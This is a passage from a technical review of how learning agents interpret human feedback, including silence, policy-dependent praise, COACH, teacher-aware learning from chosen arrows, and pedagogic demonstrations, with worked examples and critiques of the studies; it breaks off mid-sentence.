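The task made a much larger difference. In the rat game, paid workers usually responded to more than half of both the correct and the wrong actions, while in the house they usually responded to fewer than half of either. Peng and colleagues suggest that people saw little need to respond because the dog often behaved correctly without feedback. Walking across a room also takes many steps, and few people would praise each one. The workers still taught the dog successfully in 90% of the tasks, so calling them "inactive" is misleading. They presumably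 responded at moments that mattered to them, whereas SABL assumes the same rates of silence in every situation.

### What the learners gained from knowing

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that counted praise as +1 and punishment as −1, and chose the action with the highest average feedback. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0. SABL learned the correct response to all 12 rat positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

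Interpreting silence can't explain this large gap, because the SABL learner in this study assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence. Unlike the other learners, it treated feedback as evidence about the right action. It also counted only the last press after each action, so that trainers could correct a slip, while the others added up all the presses. We can't tell how much each difference contributed.

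The second volunteer study tested the interpretation of silence by comparing I-SABL with the same balanced SABL. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two learners were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the responses right, and I-SABL pulled ahead only later. This is consistent with a learner that needs some explicit feedback before it can work out what silence means.

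Only four people in this study had no experience training dogs, and about three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy. I-SABL should help most with trainers who use that strategy, so the result is weak evidence of how much it would help with the paid workers, most of whom punished mistakes explicitly.

Loftin and colleagues also simulated trainers who followed the model exactly. The learner had to find out which of 192 policies the trainer wanted in a 15-by-15 grid. The table gives the average number of steps it needed:

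| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

A learner that ignores silence needs more than twice as many steps as one that interprets it correctly, but it does eventually learn the task. A learner that interprets silence backwards usually doesn't, because when a reward-focused trainer says nothing after a mistake, it treats the silence as approval and repeats the mistake. So if the designer can't check what a trainer's silence means, ignoring it is safer.

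I-SABL seems to avoid this dilemma, since it was close to the best learner with every simulated trainer. But those trainers never changed strategy, and real ones sometimes do. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept to one strategy in 84.7% of sessions, and in another 6.9% they switched from reward-focused to balanced. One participant ignored mistakes at first because the dog was "new", but later punished them, so silence after a mistake meant something different early on than it did near the end.

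More reassuringly, Loftin and colleagues estimate that 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit responses were wrong, as were 3.4% in one of the paid studies. These figures exclude any mistakes trainers made by staying silent.

### Twenty-six people judge Pac-Man

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) varied what teachers believed silence would mean and, separately, how the learner interpreted it. The learner played Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. It learned from the game's score by Q-learning and used the teachers' judgments only to decide which moves to try.

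The method, policy shaping, first estimates how likely a move is to be good:

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Here Δ is the number of approvals a move has received minus the number of disapprovals, and C is the probability that a judgment is correct, which Cederborg and colleagues set at 0.7. One approval gives the move a value of 0.7, two give 0.84, one disapproval gives 0.3, and no judgment gives 0.5. The learner multiplies each move's value by the probability Q-learning assigns to that move, then rescales the products so they sum to 1. If Q-learning favours left over right by 0.6 to 0.4 and someone has disapproved once of going left, the products are 0.18 for left and 0.20 for right, so the learner becomes slightly more likely to go right than left.

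The 26 participants watched videos of Pac-Man games the researchers had played, and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. Nobody had told them what silence would mean, and they were silent 30% of the time. They then judged mirrored versions of the same videos, which looked like new games. Before this second round, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better.

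| Source of the judgments | Average score, first maze | Average score, second maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

(Scores are averages over 1,000 games of learning.)

People taught better than the simulated teacher, which Cederborg and colleagues call an oracle, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The oracle followed a policy that always won and approved only of moves that this policy would have made, so it criticised good moves that belonged to other ways of winning. People could approve of several ways to win. The published margins of error are too narrow, because they count 30 learning runs per person as if each came from a different person. People remain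 clearly ahead on both mazes even when each person is cautiously treated as a single observation. But the study compared them with only one oracle, and a simulated teacher that recognised several winning policies might have done much better.

This is also a problem for SABL as Loftin and colleagues used it in the rat game, because the algorithm assumes each situation has one correct action. If several actions are good and a trainer praises them all, SABL will treat the trainer as inconsistent.

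Telling people that silence would count as approval removed most or all of their advantage over the oracle. They had been told to approve explicitly only when they were sure a move was the best, so they had less reason to press the key for an ordinary good move. If the learner ignored silence in this comparison, it lost their unspoken approval of such moves. An instruction about silence can therefore do harm unless the learner interprets silence the same way.

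Cederborg and colleagues then used the judgments from the first round to vary how the learner interpreted silence. The learner did best when it treated silence as approval. This was true even when the feedback came from people who had been told that Pac-Man would take their silence as criticism.

Cederborg and colleagues ran a check that casts doubt on whether people mean silence as approval regardless of what they are told. The learner did significantly better when they replaced all the judgments with approval than when they replaced them all with criticism. The moves in the videos were better than random ones, so approving any of them helped, whatever the teacher had meant by not pressing a key. In the rat game, a dog that runs at random is wrong three times out of four, so treating silence as approval would do harm.

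### Praise that depends on what the learner usually does

SABL and policy shaping both assume that whether an action deserves praise doesn't depend on how the learner has behaved so far. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

Researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. The dog behaved as described on its first two walks. On the third, every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the feedback workers gave for its first step, which could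 range from −50 to 50.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the alright step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most trainers praised a step if the dog had been bad, but punished the same step if it had been alright or good. This is hard to explain if praise simply means "correct". However, the researchers had told people how good the dog was, which may have encouraged them to judge it by that standard.

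MacGlashan and colleagues suggest reading feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*:

advantage = Q-value of the action − average Q-value of what the learner now does

Suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 2, the long route 6 and the short route 8. If the dog crosses the green tiles 90% of the time and takes each of the other routes 5% of the time, its average is 2.5. The long route's advantage over that average is 3.5, so it deserves praise. Once the dog takes the short route 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, its average is 7.6. The long route's advantage is now −1.6, so the trainer should punish it. The short route's advantage has fallen from 5.5 to 0.4, and reaches 0 when the dog always takes that route. On this view, a trainer stops praising a good habit because there is nothing left to improve.

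The experiment supports only part of this. A dog that keeps taking the alright route is doing what it usually does, so the advantage is 0 and people should have given it neutral feedback. Instead, they gave it the most negative average feedback of the three dogs, although the difference from the good dog was not significant. They may have punished the alright dog for failing to improve, judging it against what they hoped for rather than its current average. The experiment also couldn't show whether praise for ideal behaviour fades to nothing, because no dog took the best route on the last walk.

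### How COACH learns from the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner on this idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It stores adjustable numbers θ that determine how likely it is to take each action in each state. After each action, it changes them by

Δθ = learning rate × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability / the action's probability)

The gradient is the direction in which moving θ makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction and punishment moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability keeps the learner from favouring actions merely because it takes them often.

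A robot that can go up or right might go up with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). After it goes up, θ changes by learning rate × feedback × (1 − p). If p is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1, praise (feedback of 1) raises p to 0.62, punishment (−1) lowers it to 0.38, and silence (0) leaves it at 0.5.

COACH works without information about whether a trainer is reward-focused or punishment-focused. It can't learn anything from her silence, but she can stop praising without undoing the lesson. If she reduces her praise instead of withholding it, TAMER starts to rate a good move that used to earn 1 and now earns 0.1 below a worse one that once earned 0.5. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER unlearned a behaviour for this kind of reason in their work with a robot.

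MacGlashan and colleagues taught the robot, a TurtleBot, five behaviours. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, lists navigation and following among them. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds using noisy features from camera images, which the trainer could not see. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, or roughly 6 to 24 of the robot's decisions. COACH therefore applied each press to an action a fixed number of steps back, and to earlier actions with decreasing weight. The trainer could choose how far back her feedback reached. The demonstration shows that the method can work on a fast robot with noisy inputs, but not that people without training could use it, because the researchers did the teaching.

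*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in the game Minecraft.

COACH is called "convergent" because its basic update has been proved to reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can still behave sub-optimally with advantage feedback. They proposed a variant, episodic COACH, and proved that it converges whether the trainer gives feedback about the advantage, the reward or the correct policy. The broader guarantee matters because the result for the alright dog suggests that real feedback is not exactly an advantage.

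### Has the trainer finished, or is she tired?

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a shrinking advantage could explain this, but so could tiredness. A learner should respond differently in each case. If the trainer is satisfied, the learner should carry on as before, but if she is tired, it may still be making mistakes that she no longer corrects.

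In the house, 20 of the workers trained the dog more than once on at least one task, for 54 such tasks in total. Feedback decreased in 70% of them. Peng and colleagues found that the dog had reached its goal before 84% of the decreases, and take this as support for the idea that people give less feedback after success. But the dog learned 90% of all the tasks, so most decreases would have followed a success even if the two were unrelated. To show a connection, we would need to know how often feedback decreased after a failure. In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, players gave more rewards per action as training went on, once they could see that the training was working.

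Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tried to stop feedback from fading. They programmed a TAMER agent playing Tetris to choose worse moves when its trainer had recently given little feedback. They hoped this would prompt the trainer to give more feedback, and that the extra feedback would produce a better player. One comparison group trained agents that always made the move they rated highest. Another trained agents that made worse moves according to how often a different trainer had given feedback, so the timing of those moves was unrelated to their own trainer's attention.

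The plan mostly failed. Across all the trainers in the analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, and the well-behaved agents learned to play significantly better than those in either other group. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had become reasonably good, reasoning that misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that always plays badly. In this subset, trainers of the responsive agents gave more feedback than trainers of the well-behaved ones, but with 10 and 16 people, the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). They present this as a way to increase feedback, which overstates the evidence because they selected trainers by how well their agents played, and the misbehaviour itself could have affected that.

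Even if the trick produces more feedback, the extra feedback may be of little use. Judgments of bad moves help an agent tell bad moves from worse ones, but to play well it needs to choose among the best few. Knox and colleagues also suggest that trainers may have become frustrated and judged less well.

In a separate experiment, 27 people were told they were teaching a Tetris agent, and 30 were told they were critiquing a recording of one. The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned about equally well. This seems to conflict with the conclusion from the garden experiments that people use rewards as messages, since a recording can't receive messages. But how often people press a key is a crude measure of what they mean by it, and both groups watched an agent that was improving.

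Competition has also had little effect. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, trained TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario. Some could see how their agent ranked against those of family or friends training in the same room. These participants gave slightly more feedback (p = 0.05 in one comparison and 0.15 in another). Li and colleagues say that competition also motivated people to train better agents, but neither difference in performance was close to significant.

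### Whether to model the habit

The best evidence that a learner should model its trainer's habits is the comparison of I-SABL with SABL, and most of that evidence comes from people who train dogs. But the contrast between the rat game and the house suggests that the meaning of silence depends more on the task than on the person. A designer therefore can't measure a trainer's habits once and build them into every machine she will use. A learner that infers those habits has to start again with each new task, and it will have little feedback to infer them from at the beginning, when teaching matters most. So it should start by treating silence as uninformative and revise that assumption only when explicit feedback gives it a reason to.

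Changing standards are a somewhat different problem, because a learner can allow for them without a detailed model of the trainer. Pref-GUIDE does this by comparing only ratings given close together, on the assumption that the trainer's standard hardly changes in that time. COACH assumes that the standard is the learner's own current behaviour. If trainers instead judge against the progress they had hoped for, as the punishment of the "alright" dog suggests, short-term comparisons should work better than COACH's approach, because they don't depend on where the standard comes from.

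How quickly a learner should revise its interpretation of feedback is still unsettled in 2026. Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods in which rewards or guidance can change during training, and describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner as unresolved. A learner that adapts slowly keeps misreading a human trainer who has changed her strategy, but one that adapts quickly may reinterpret all her earlier silences because she looked away for a minute.

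## Teaching a coloured reward map by choosing arrows

A trainer's silence is ambiguous because the learner can't see what she was choosing between. If she picks a signal from a visible list, the learner can also learn from the signals she passed over. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan, 2022) gives the example of a teacher who has in mind a blue sphere, a red sphere or a blue cone, and may name one colour or one shape. If she says "blue", a literal learner still has two candidates. A teacher-aware learner favours the blue sphere, reasoning that she would have said "cone" if she had meant the cone.

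How far the learner should favour the sphere depends on how the teacher chooses her words. If she always uses the clearest word available, "blue" can only mean the sphere. If she instead picks each true word in proportion to a literal learner's chance of guessing right after hearing it, she says "blue" half the time for the blue sphere and a third of the time for the cone. The probability of the sphere after hearing "blue" is then 0.6. If she picks true words at random, it is 0.5, the same as the literal learner's estimate.

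*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* extends this reasoning to unknowns that can take any value, such as the reward of each tile on a map. The researchers tested the method mostly with simulated teachers but also ran a small study with people.

### Ten arrows on a grid

Twenty university students, ten women and ten men, volunteered as teachers. Each received a 5-by-5 map of tiles coloured as good, bad or neutral, and had to teach it to a learner that started with random rewards. The screen showed the learner's current reward map throughout. Because similar shades are hard to compare, a second map showed the learner's most likely move from each tile.

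In each round, the program picked ten tiles at random and drew an arrow on each. The student chose the arrow that seemed most helpful given the learner's current map, telling the learner to go in that direction from that tile. The learner then updated its rewards, the colours changed, and ten new arrows appeared. The published learning curves cover about 30 rounds.

Students taught each of five maps twice, once to a literal learner and once to a teacher-aware one, in random order. For a given student and map, both learners began with the same random rewards, so neither could benefit from a better starting point.

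The arrows were probably always correct, because the main text describes each one as showing the direction the learner "should go", but the paper never confirms this. The supplement is less specific about the human study, mentioning only that the program drew arrows on ten random tiles. For the corresponding experiment with a machine teacher, it describes sampling from all possible combinations of tile and direction, which would include wrong moves.

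If all the arrows on offer were correct, the students couldn't teach the learner anything false, and they only decided which correct arrow the learner most needed next. This suits an experiment about selection, but a program that can draw ten correct arrows must already know the reward function. A real user would be offered some wrong arrows, and her choice would have to show which ones were right as well as which was most useful.

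### What one arrow teaches a literal learner

The learner uses the Boltzmann model with Q-values. Its loss on an arrow is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to that move, so the loss is small if the learner already expected the arrow. A literal learner changes its rewards a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new rewards = old rewards − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the step size. Suppose all rewards are 0, β in the Boltzmann formula is 1, and only the next tile counts. The learner then gives each of the four directions a probability of 0.25. An arrow is in effect a comparison of one neighbour with the other three. At η = 0.1, an arrow pointing right raises the reward of the tile on the right by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 and lowers the reward of each of the other three neighbours by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

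The real learner also looked further ahead, so one arrow could affect more tiles. In an example from the supplement, the tile the arrow pointed to gained reward, while the tile it started from and the surrounding ones lost some.

The learner stored a separate reward for each of the 25 tiles and did not use the fact that tiles of the same colour share a reward, so what it learned about one good tile did not help it with another. A student who had taught one map had to teach the next from scratch.

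### Scoring how useful an example is

The algorithm builds on *iterative machine teaching*, in which a teacher that knows the right answer picks one example per round to bring the learner closer to it. This lets the teacher respond to what the learner has understood so far, whereas much of the earlier work on machine teaching had the teacher design the whole set of examples in advance.

To choose, the teacher gives each example a score called its *teaching volume*:

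teaching volume = 2η × (learner's loss now − loss with the true rewards) − η² × (length of the gradient)²

The first part is large when the learner still gets the example wrong and the true rewards would get it right. The second part penalises examples that would make the learner take too large a step. The ideal score would be the reduction in the squared distance between the learner's rewards and the true ones, but computing it requires the learner's internal numbers. This formula needs only the learner's predictions for the available examples, and for convex (bowl-shaped) losses its score never exceeds the actual reduction. The students worked without a formula, but they could compare the coloured map of the learner's rewards with the map they were teaching.

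In a simple example, a learner has one number to learn. The true value is 1, and the learner starts at 0. It predicts an answer by multiplying its number by x, and its loss is half the squared error. The teacher can show it x = 1 with the answer 1, or x = 0.5 with the answer 0.5. The learner takes small steps of η = 0.1 rather than dividing the answer by x to get the true value immediately, because that shortcut usually doesn't exist when there are many unknowns.

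- For x = 1, the gradient is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, so the learner moves to 0.10. The teaching volume is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.09.
- For x = 0.5, the gradient is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25, so the learner moves to 0.025. The teaching volume is about 0.024.

A helpful teacher therefore shows x = 1.

### Learning from the options she passed over

The teacher-aware learner assumes that the probability of the teacher choosing an example is proportional to exp(β × teaching volume). This is the Boltzmann model again, but β now measures how reliably she picks the most useful example, not how reliably she picks the best move. The learner doesn't know the true rewards that the formula requires, so it works out how its own estimate would have to change to make her choice more likely. It first takes the literal step and then adds a correction:

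new estimate = literal estimate − 2βη² × (gradient of the chosen example − average gradient of all the examples on offer)

The average weights each example by the learner's estimate of the probability that the teacher would choose it. The correction moves the learner further toward the chosen example and away from what the other examples would have taught it.

Setting β = 10 makes 2βη² equal to 0.2, and we treat the two examples as equally likely choices. If the teacher shows x = 1, the literal step takes the learner to 0.10, where the gradients are −0.9 for x = 1 and −0.225 for x = 0.5, averaging −0.5625. The correction is −0.2 × (−0.9 + 0.5625) ≈ 0.07, so the aware learner ends at about 0.17.

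Suppose the teacher picks at random and x = 0.5 comes up. The literal learner moves to 0.025. The aware learner adds a correction of about −0.07, which takes it to −0.05, further from the truth than where it started. The example was true, but the aware learner also treated the absence of x = 1 as evidence, which was a mistake because the teacher hadn't chosen to leave it out.

When the teacher picks at random, the two learners do about equally well, with estimates averaging about 0.06 after one round. But the aware learner's two possible results are almost three times as far apart as the literal learner's, so its performance depends much more on luck.

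The choice of β makes a great difference. At β = 10, the full formula gives the chosen example a probability of about 51%, so treating the odds as equal changed almost nothing. For larger values it has to use the real odds:

| β | Estimate after x = 1 | Estimate after x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal learner) | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.61 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | −0.025 |
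| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

At β = 100, the learner gains six times as much from a good choice as it would from the example's literal content alone, and a bad choice sets it back seriously. At β = 10,000, the correction disappears because, after the literal step, the learner's model already gives the example a probability of almost 1, so the fact that the teacher chose it adds no information.

The correction can lower a tile's reward even when the rejected arrow pointing to it was correct. In the earlier example, the learner's rewards are all 0. If β = 10, the odds are equal and the ten arrows are far enough apart not to affect the same tiles, the tile that the chosen arrow points to gains about 0.21 instead of 0.075, while each tile that a rejected arrow points to loses 0.015. A student may have passed over an arrow only because another was more urgent, but the learner still counts this slightly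 against the tile it pointed to. The tile's reward can recover if she later chooses that arrow or a similar one.

### What the improvement theorem guarantees

The researchers prove that, under certain conditions and with a large enough β, the aware learner ends a round at least as close to the truth as a literal learner that started it with the same estimate. Besides convex losses and gradients of limited size, the theorem requires the following:

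1. The teacher chooses the example with the highest teaching volume.
2. After the literal step, the learner's own calculation also ranks that example first.
3. A further step on that example would take the learner further towards the truth than a further step on the runner-up.

In the one-number problem, all three hold when the teacher shows x = 1, but the first and third fail when x = 0.5 comes up at random.

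A second result is that, over the whole course of teaching, the aware learner converges no more slowly than the literal one, apart from a small error. This further requires that the teacher has a sufficiently varied set of examples to choose from in each round, and that a learner that is closer to the truth than another is still closer after each gets its best example.

The proof of these guarantees uses a β so large that the correction becomes tiny while still pointing the right way, as in the bottom rows of the table. It shows that awareness need not hurt, but not that it helps much at the values of β people would use. The theorem also assumes that the loss depends on the unknowns through a single weighted sum. The loss on an arrow depends on long-run values, which involve choosing the best of many routes, so the theorem may not cover the students' task.

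In experiments with a machine teacher, the aware learner had converged after 2,000 rounds in tasks that included image classification, simplifying equations and learning maps of 8 by 8 tiles. The literal learner had made only limited progress in most of these tasks. It did only slightly better with carefully selected examples than with random ones, so much of the benefit of a good teacher depended on the learner being aware of the teacher. The aware learner outperformed the literal one even when it saw only one rejected example alongside the chosen one.

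The researchers also tried a hostile teacher that always chose the least useful example. A literal learner barely improved, but an aware learner that modelled the hostility with a negative β still learned well. In the one-number problem, a learner with β = −10 estimates 0.10 from the choice of x = 0.5, which is as good as a literal learner's estimate from the best example. A learner can therefore benefit from modelling even an unhelpful teacher, as long as the model is right.

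Some of these gains may come from larger steps. In the one-number problem, a literal learner with a step size of 0.17 would get from 0 to 0.17 without reasoning about the teacher. In the 8-by-8 maps, η was 0.001 and β was 25,000, so the difference between the chosen gradient and the average counted 50 times as much as the chosen gradient. With many unknowns, the correction also changes the direction of the step, which a larger η can't do. But every learner in the machine experiments used the same η, so we can't tell how much of the gap a literal learner with larger steps would have closed.

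### What happened when students taught

After the teaching, the researchers measured how far the learner's rewards were from the true map, how much its policy differed from the one the true map implies, and how much reward it earned.

The aware learner did significantly better on every measure for all five maps, in paired tests that compared the two learners each student had taught. The largest p-value was about 5 in a million. If each test used one pair of results per student, even that p-value implies an average advantage of roughly 1.4 times its standard deviation across students, so the result can't depend on a few gifted teachers. The paper shows the size of the advantage only in charts and doesn't report how many rounds of teaching it saved.

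Aware learners did worse on every map when taught by students than when taught by the machine. The researchers expected this because the learner interpreted the students' choices with a formula written for the machine teacher. That teacher ranks arrows by teaching volume, and there was no reason to think that people do the same.

In another condition, a program replaced the students and chose among the ten arrows at random. The aware learner then had no advantage, and its results varied much more. The researchers take this to mean that the learner inferred too much from random choices, and that the students had chosen cooperatively.

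The random program taught only the aware learner. Without a literal learner taught the same way, we can't separate the effect of over-interpretation from that of random arrows being less useful in themselves. In the one-number problem, a literal learner reaches 0.10 with a helpful teacher and averages about 0.06 with a random one. An aware learner with a random teacher also averages about 0.06, so over-interpretation doesn't explain the difference. The greater variability is better evidence of over-interpretation, which also increases variability in the calculation above.

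Still, the control shows that the correction doesn't help with every teacher. The students' choices must have contained something useful that random ones lacked. This result fits Milli and Dragan's proof that literal learners are more robust to mistakes about the teacher, although the proof concerns a different kind of task.

### How much depends on the setting

The students' job was unusually easy because they could see both the true map and the learner's current one, and could find a helpful arrow largely by comparing the two. A teacher whose goal is only in her head can't make that comparison, and a robot with a large neural network has no 25-tile map to show her. In the dog task, a detailed display wasn't enough for most people, but they had to reverse an early lesson. The students didn't, because a correct arrow stayed correct throughout.

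The researchers also asked the students to choose the most helpful arrow, so the study shows that people can select examples cooperatively when told to, but not that they do so unprompted. Unlike the players in Sophie's Kitchen, the students couldn't use the interface for anything except picking an arrow.

Twenty people are enough to detect such a consistent advantage, but all were university student volunteers, and the paper doesn't report whether any had studied machine learning. They used the interface in a Jupyter notebook, a tool that mixes text with runnable code. Older people, or people who had never used such a tool, might choose less consistently. The random control suggests that the aware learner would then lose its advantage.

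A bigger gap in the report of the human study is that the researchers don't give the value of β they used with the students or explain how they chose it. For the machine experiments, they searched for a suitable value in each task and settled on values from 1,000 to 60,000. In one image task they also lowered β over time, because the learner's model of the teacher became less accurate towards the end. If they tried several values with the students and kept the one that worked best, the published advantage would partly reflect that choice, and a household robot couldn't be tuned the same way because it wouldn't have a true map to tune β against.

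The researchers acknowledge that the students may not all have taught in the same way, or even consistently, but they don't analyse how individuals chose. The data for this would be easy to collect. For every round, they could calculate the teaching volume of all ten arrows and check how often each student picked the best one, then estimate each student's β separately. A student with a β near 0 chooses almost at random, and should get a literal learner. Some students may also have had habits that no value of β describes, such as always picking the arrow closest to a good tile or finishing one corner before starting another. The formula was close enough to what the students did to be useful, but without this analysis we don't know which part of their behaviour it captured.

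The aware learner also assumes that its teacher believes she is teaching a literal learner, and better estimates of β wouldn't help if that assumption is wrong. The students watched the map change after every choice, and may have noticed that tiles they had said nothing about were losing reward. Someone who understood this could start choosing arrows for their effects on other tiles, which would make the assumption false. Thirty rounds may be too few for this, but someone who taught the same robot for months would have plenty of time to notice.

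### Later work on selecting and interpreting lessons

*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) found a similar dependence on the teacher in simulations where an artificial tutor demonstrates a goal by picking coloured objects. Picking orange and then pink achieves two different goals at once, so a pedagogic tutor avoids that sequence, while a literal tutor may use it. The learner benefited from extra "pragmatic" training when its tutor was pedagogic, and this combination gave the best results.

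However, "pragmatic" means something different there. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), which explains the method in more detail, a pragmatic learner gets a bonus when it can recognise from its own behaviour which goal it was pursuing. This trains it to act in ways that make its goal clear, which helps it recognise goals more accurately in the tutor's demonstrations. It doesn't compare the demonstration it saw with those the tutor left out. The results therefore support the general idea that a learner should match its teacher, but they don't test the correction for unchosen arrows.

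Some of the same researchers later worked with human teachers on a more complex task. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which a person works with a team of robot scouts. According to Yuan's account of the game, the scouts propose moves, the player accepts or rejects each one, and the scouts use these answers to work out how much the player cares about each of several competing goals. The player also has to work out what the scouts currently believe.

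*Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an article from BIGAI, the Beijing research institute where several of the researchers worked, reports that the scouts' estimates matched the players' values as early as a quarter of the way through the game. Players needed until about halfway to estimate the scouts' values accurately. The scouts' early success is encouraging for a yes-or-no interface, but the game didn't repeat the test with the arrows. The three groups of players differed in how much the scouts explained to them, not in whether the scouts learned literally. The game also showed players the values they were supposed to have, so they too were passing on someone else's goal.

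In 2026, Larian and colleagues returned to the machine-teaching question of which lessons to give. They proposed a method that treats each piece of feedback as one or more inequalities that the true reward function must satisfy. For example, a correct arrow pointing right means that going right is at least as good as going up, down or left, which gives three inequalities. A second correct arrow adds nothing if the first has already ruled out the same reward functions.

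Their algorithm first selects environments whose layouts rule out different reward functions, then inexpensive feedback within each. With the same budget, this led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the teaching evenly. The students' learner, by contrast, was taught on one map at a time and tested on that same map.

The learner in this newer work keeps every reward function that fits the feedback and infers nothing from the feedback it didn't get. It could in principle gain from a correction like the one for unchosen arrows, but only if it knew how the teacher selects feedback. That is simple to arrange when the teacher is Larian and colleagues' algorithm, but the algorithm needs the true reward function to make its selection. When a person teaches a robot what she wants, only she has that function, so she has to select the feedback herself.

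## Demonstrations on coloured tiles: should the learner assume it is being taught?

In the arrow study, the learner had a list of the ten arrows the student could choose from. Someone demonstrating a route can take any path she likes, so a learner that draws conclusions from the paths she avoided has to guess which ones she considered and whether she was thinking about the learner at all.

### Doing a task and showing it

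In *Showing versus doing*, Ho and colleagues asked how people change their behaviour when someone is going to learn from it. In their example, a cook preparing chicken in front of a beginner may wash her hands thoroughly where he can see, so that he understands that raw meat mustn't touch the other food.

They model such a teacher in three steps:

1. Someone who is only *doing* the task picks her moves by the Boltzmann model, so good moves are likely and bad ones rare.
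2. An *observer* who assumes that she is doing the task uses Bayesian inference to work out how probable each reward function is, given her path.
3. Someone who is *showing* the task imagines this observer and favours paths that would lead him to the right answer:

P(path | reward function) ∝ P(observer infers this reward function | path)^α

The number α sets how strongly she favours them. At α = 0 she picks paths at random.

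In the simplest case that Ho and colleagues consider, the floor is three tiles wide and two high. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is in one of the two top corners. She can reach the left corner in two moves, either left and then up or up and then left. Suppose that someone who is only doing the task makes each of the two useful first moves 45% of the time and steps the wrong way 10% of the time. A first step to the left then raises the observer's belief in the left corner from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82. A first step up leaves it at 0.5, because she would go up equally often for either corner. To show that the goal is in the left corner, she should therefore go left first. Ho and colleagues prove that this path is still better evidence once the observer has seen all of it, because a noisy demonstrator is more likely to end up in the wrong corner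 after going up first.

In their first experiment, 59 Mechanical Turk workers moved around a larger grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, the model predicted that people who were showing would approach from a particular side. They did so in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing swerved more often, so they apparently have ways of teaching that aren't in the model. Ho and colleagues noticed the swerving only when they looked at the paths, and suggest that it may signal a direct approach to a goal that lies diagonally.

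In the second experiment, white tiles were worth 0 points and a yellow tile ended the round. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. Ho and colleagues told sixty workers which colours were safe, and later excluded two of them because of missing data. All the workers earned points for their own route. Those in the showing group also earned whatever another person would score on a different grid after watching them.

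People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it visited a greater variety of safe colours and often stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also walked in loops, returning to an earlier tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. Walking from orange to purple and back doesn't help complete the task, but it can show an observer that both colours are safe.

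These detours didn't lower anyone's score, since there was no penalty for safe tiles or extra steps. The two groups earned about the same number of points on their own routes. Someone teaching a household robot would probably take fewer detours, because each one takes time.

The showing model described the teachers' paths better than a model of someone only doing the task. It has four adjustable parameters and the other model has one, so flexibility could explain part of its advantage. But the simpler model better described the paths of people who were only doing the task.

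Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which takes every demonstration literally. It generally recovered the true rewards better from people who were showing than from people who were doing. So a literal learner benefits from a good teacher even though it doesn't assume it is being taught. They left for later the question of whether a learner that does assume this would benefit more.

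### A walk on the pavement

Milli and Dragan studied this question and also asked what happens if the learner is wrong about the teacher. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal teacher is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

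Suppose the robot considers the two possibilities equally likely and sees the person walk on the pavement. A literal learner calculates the probability that grass is fine as

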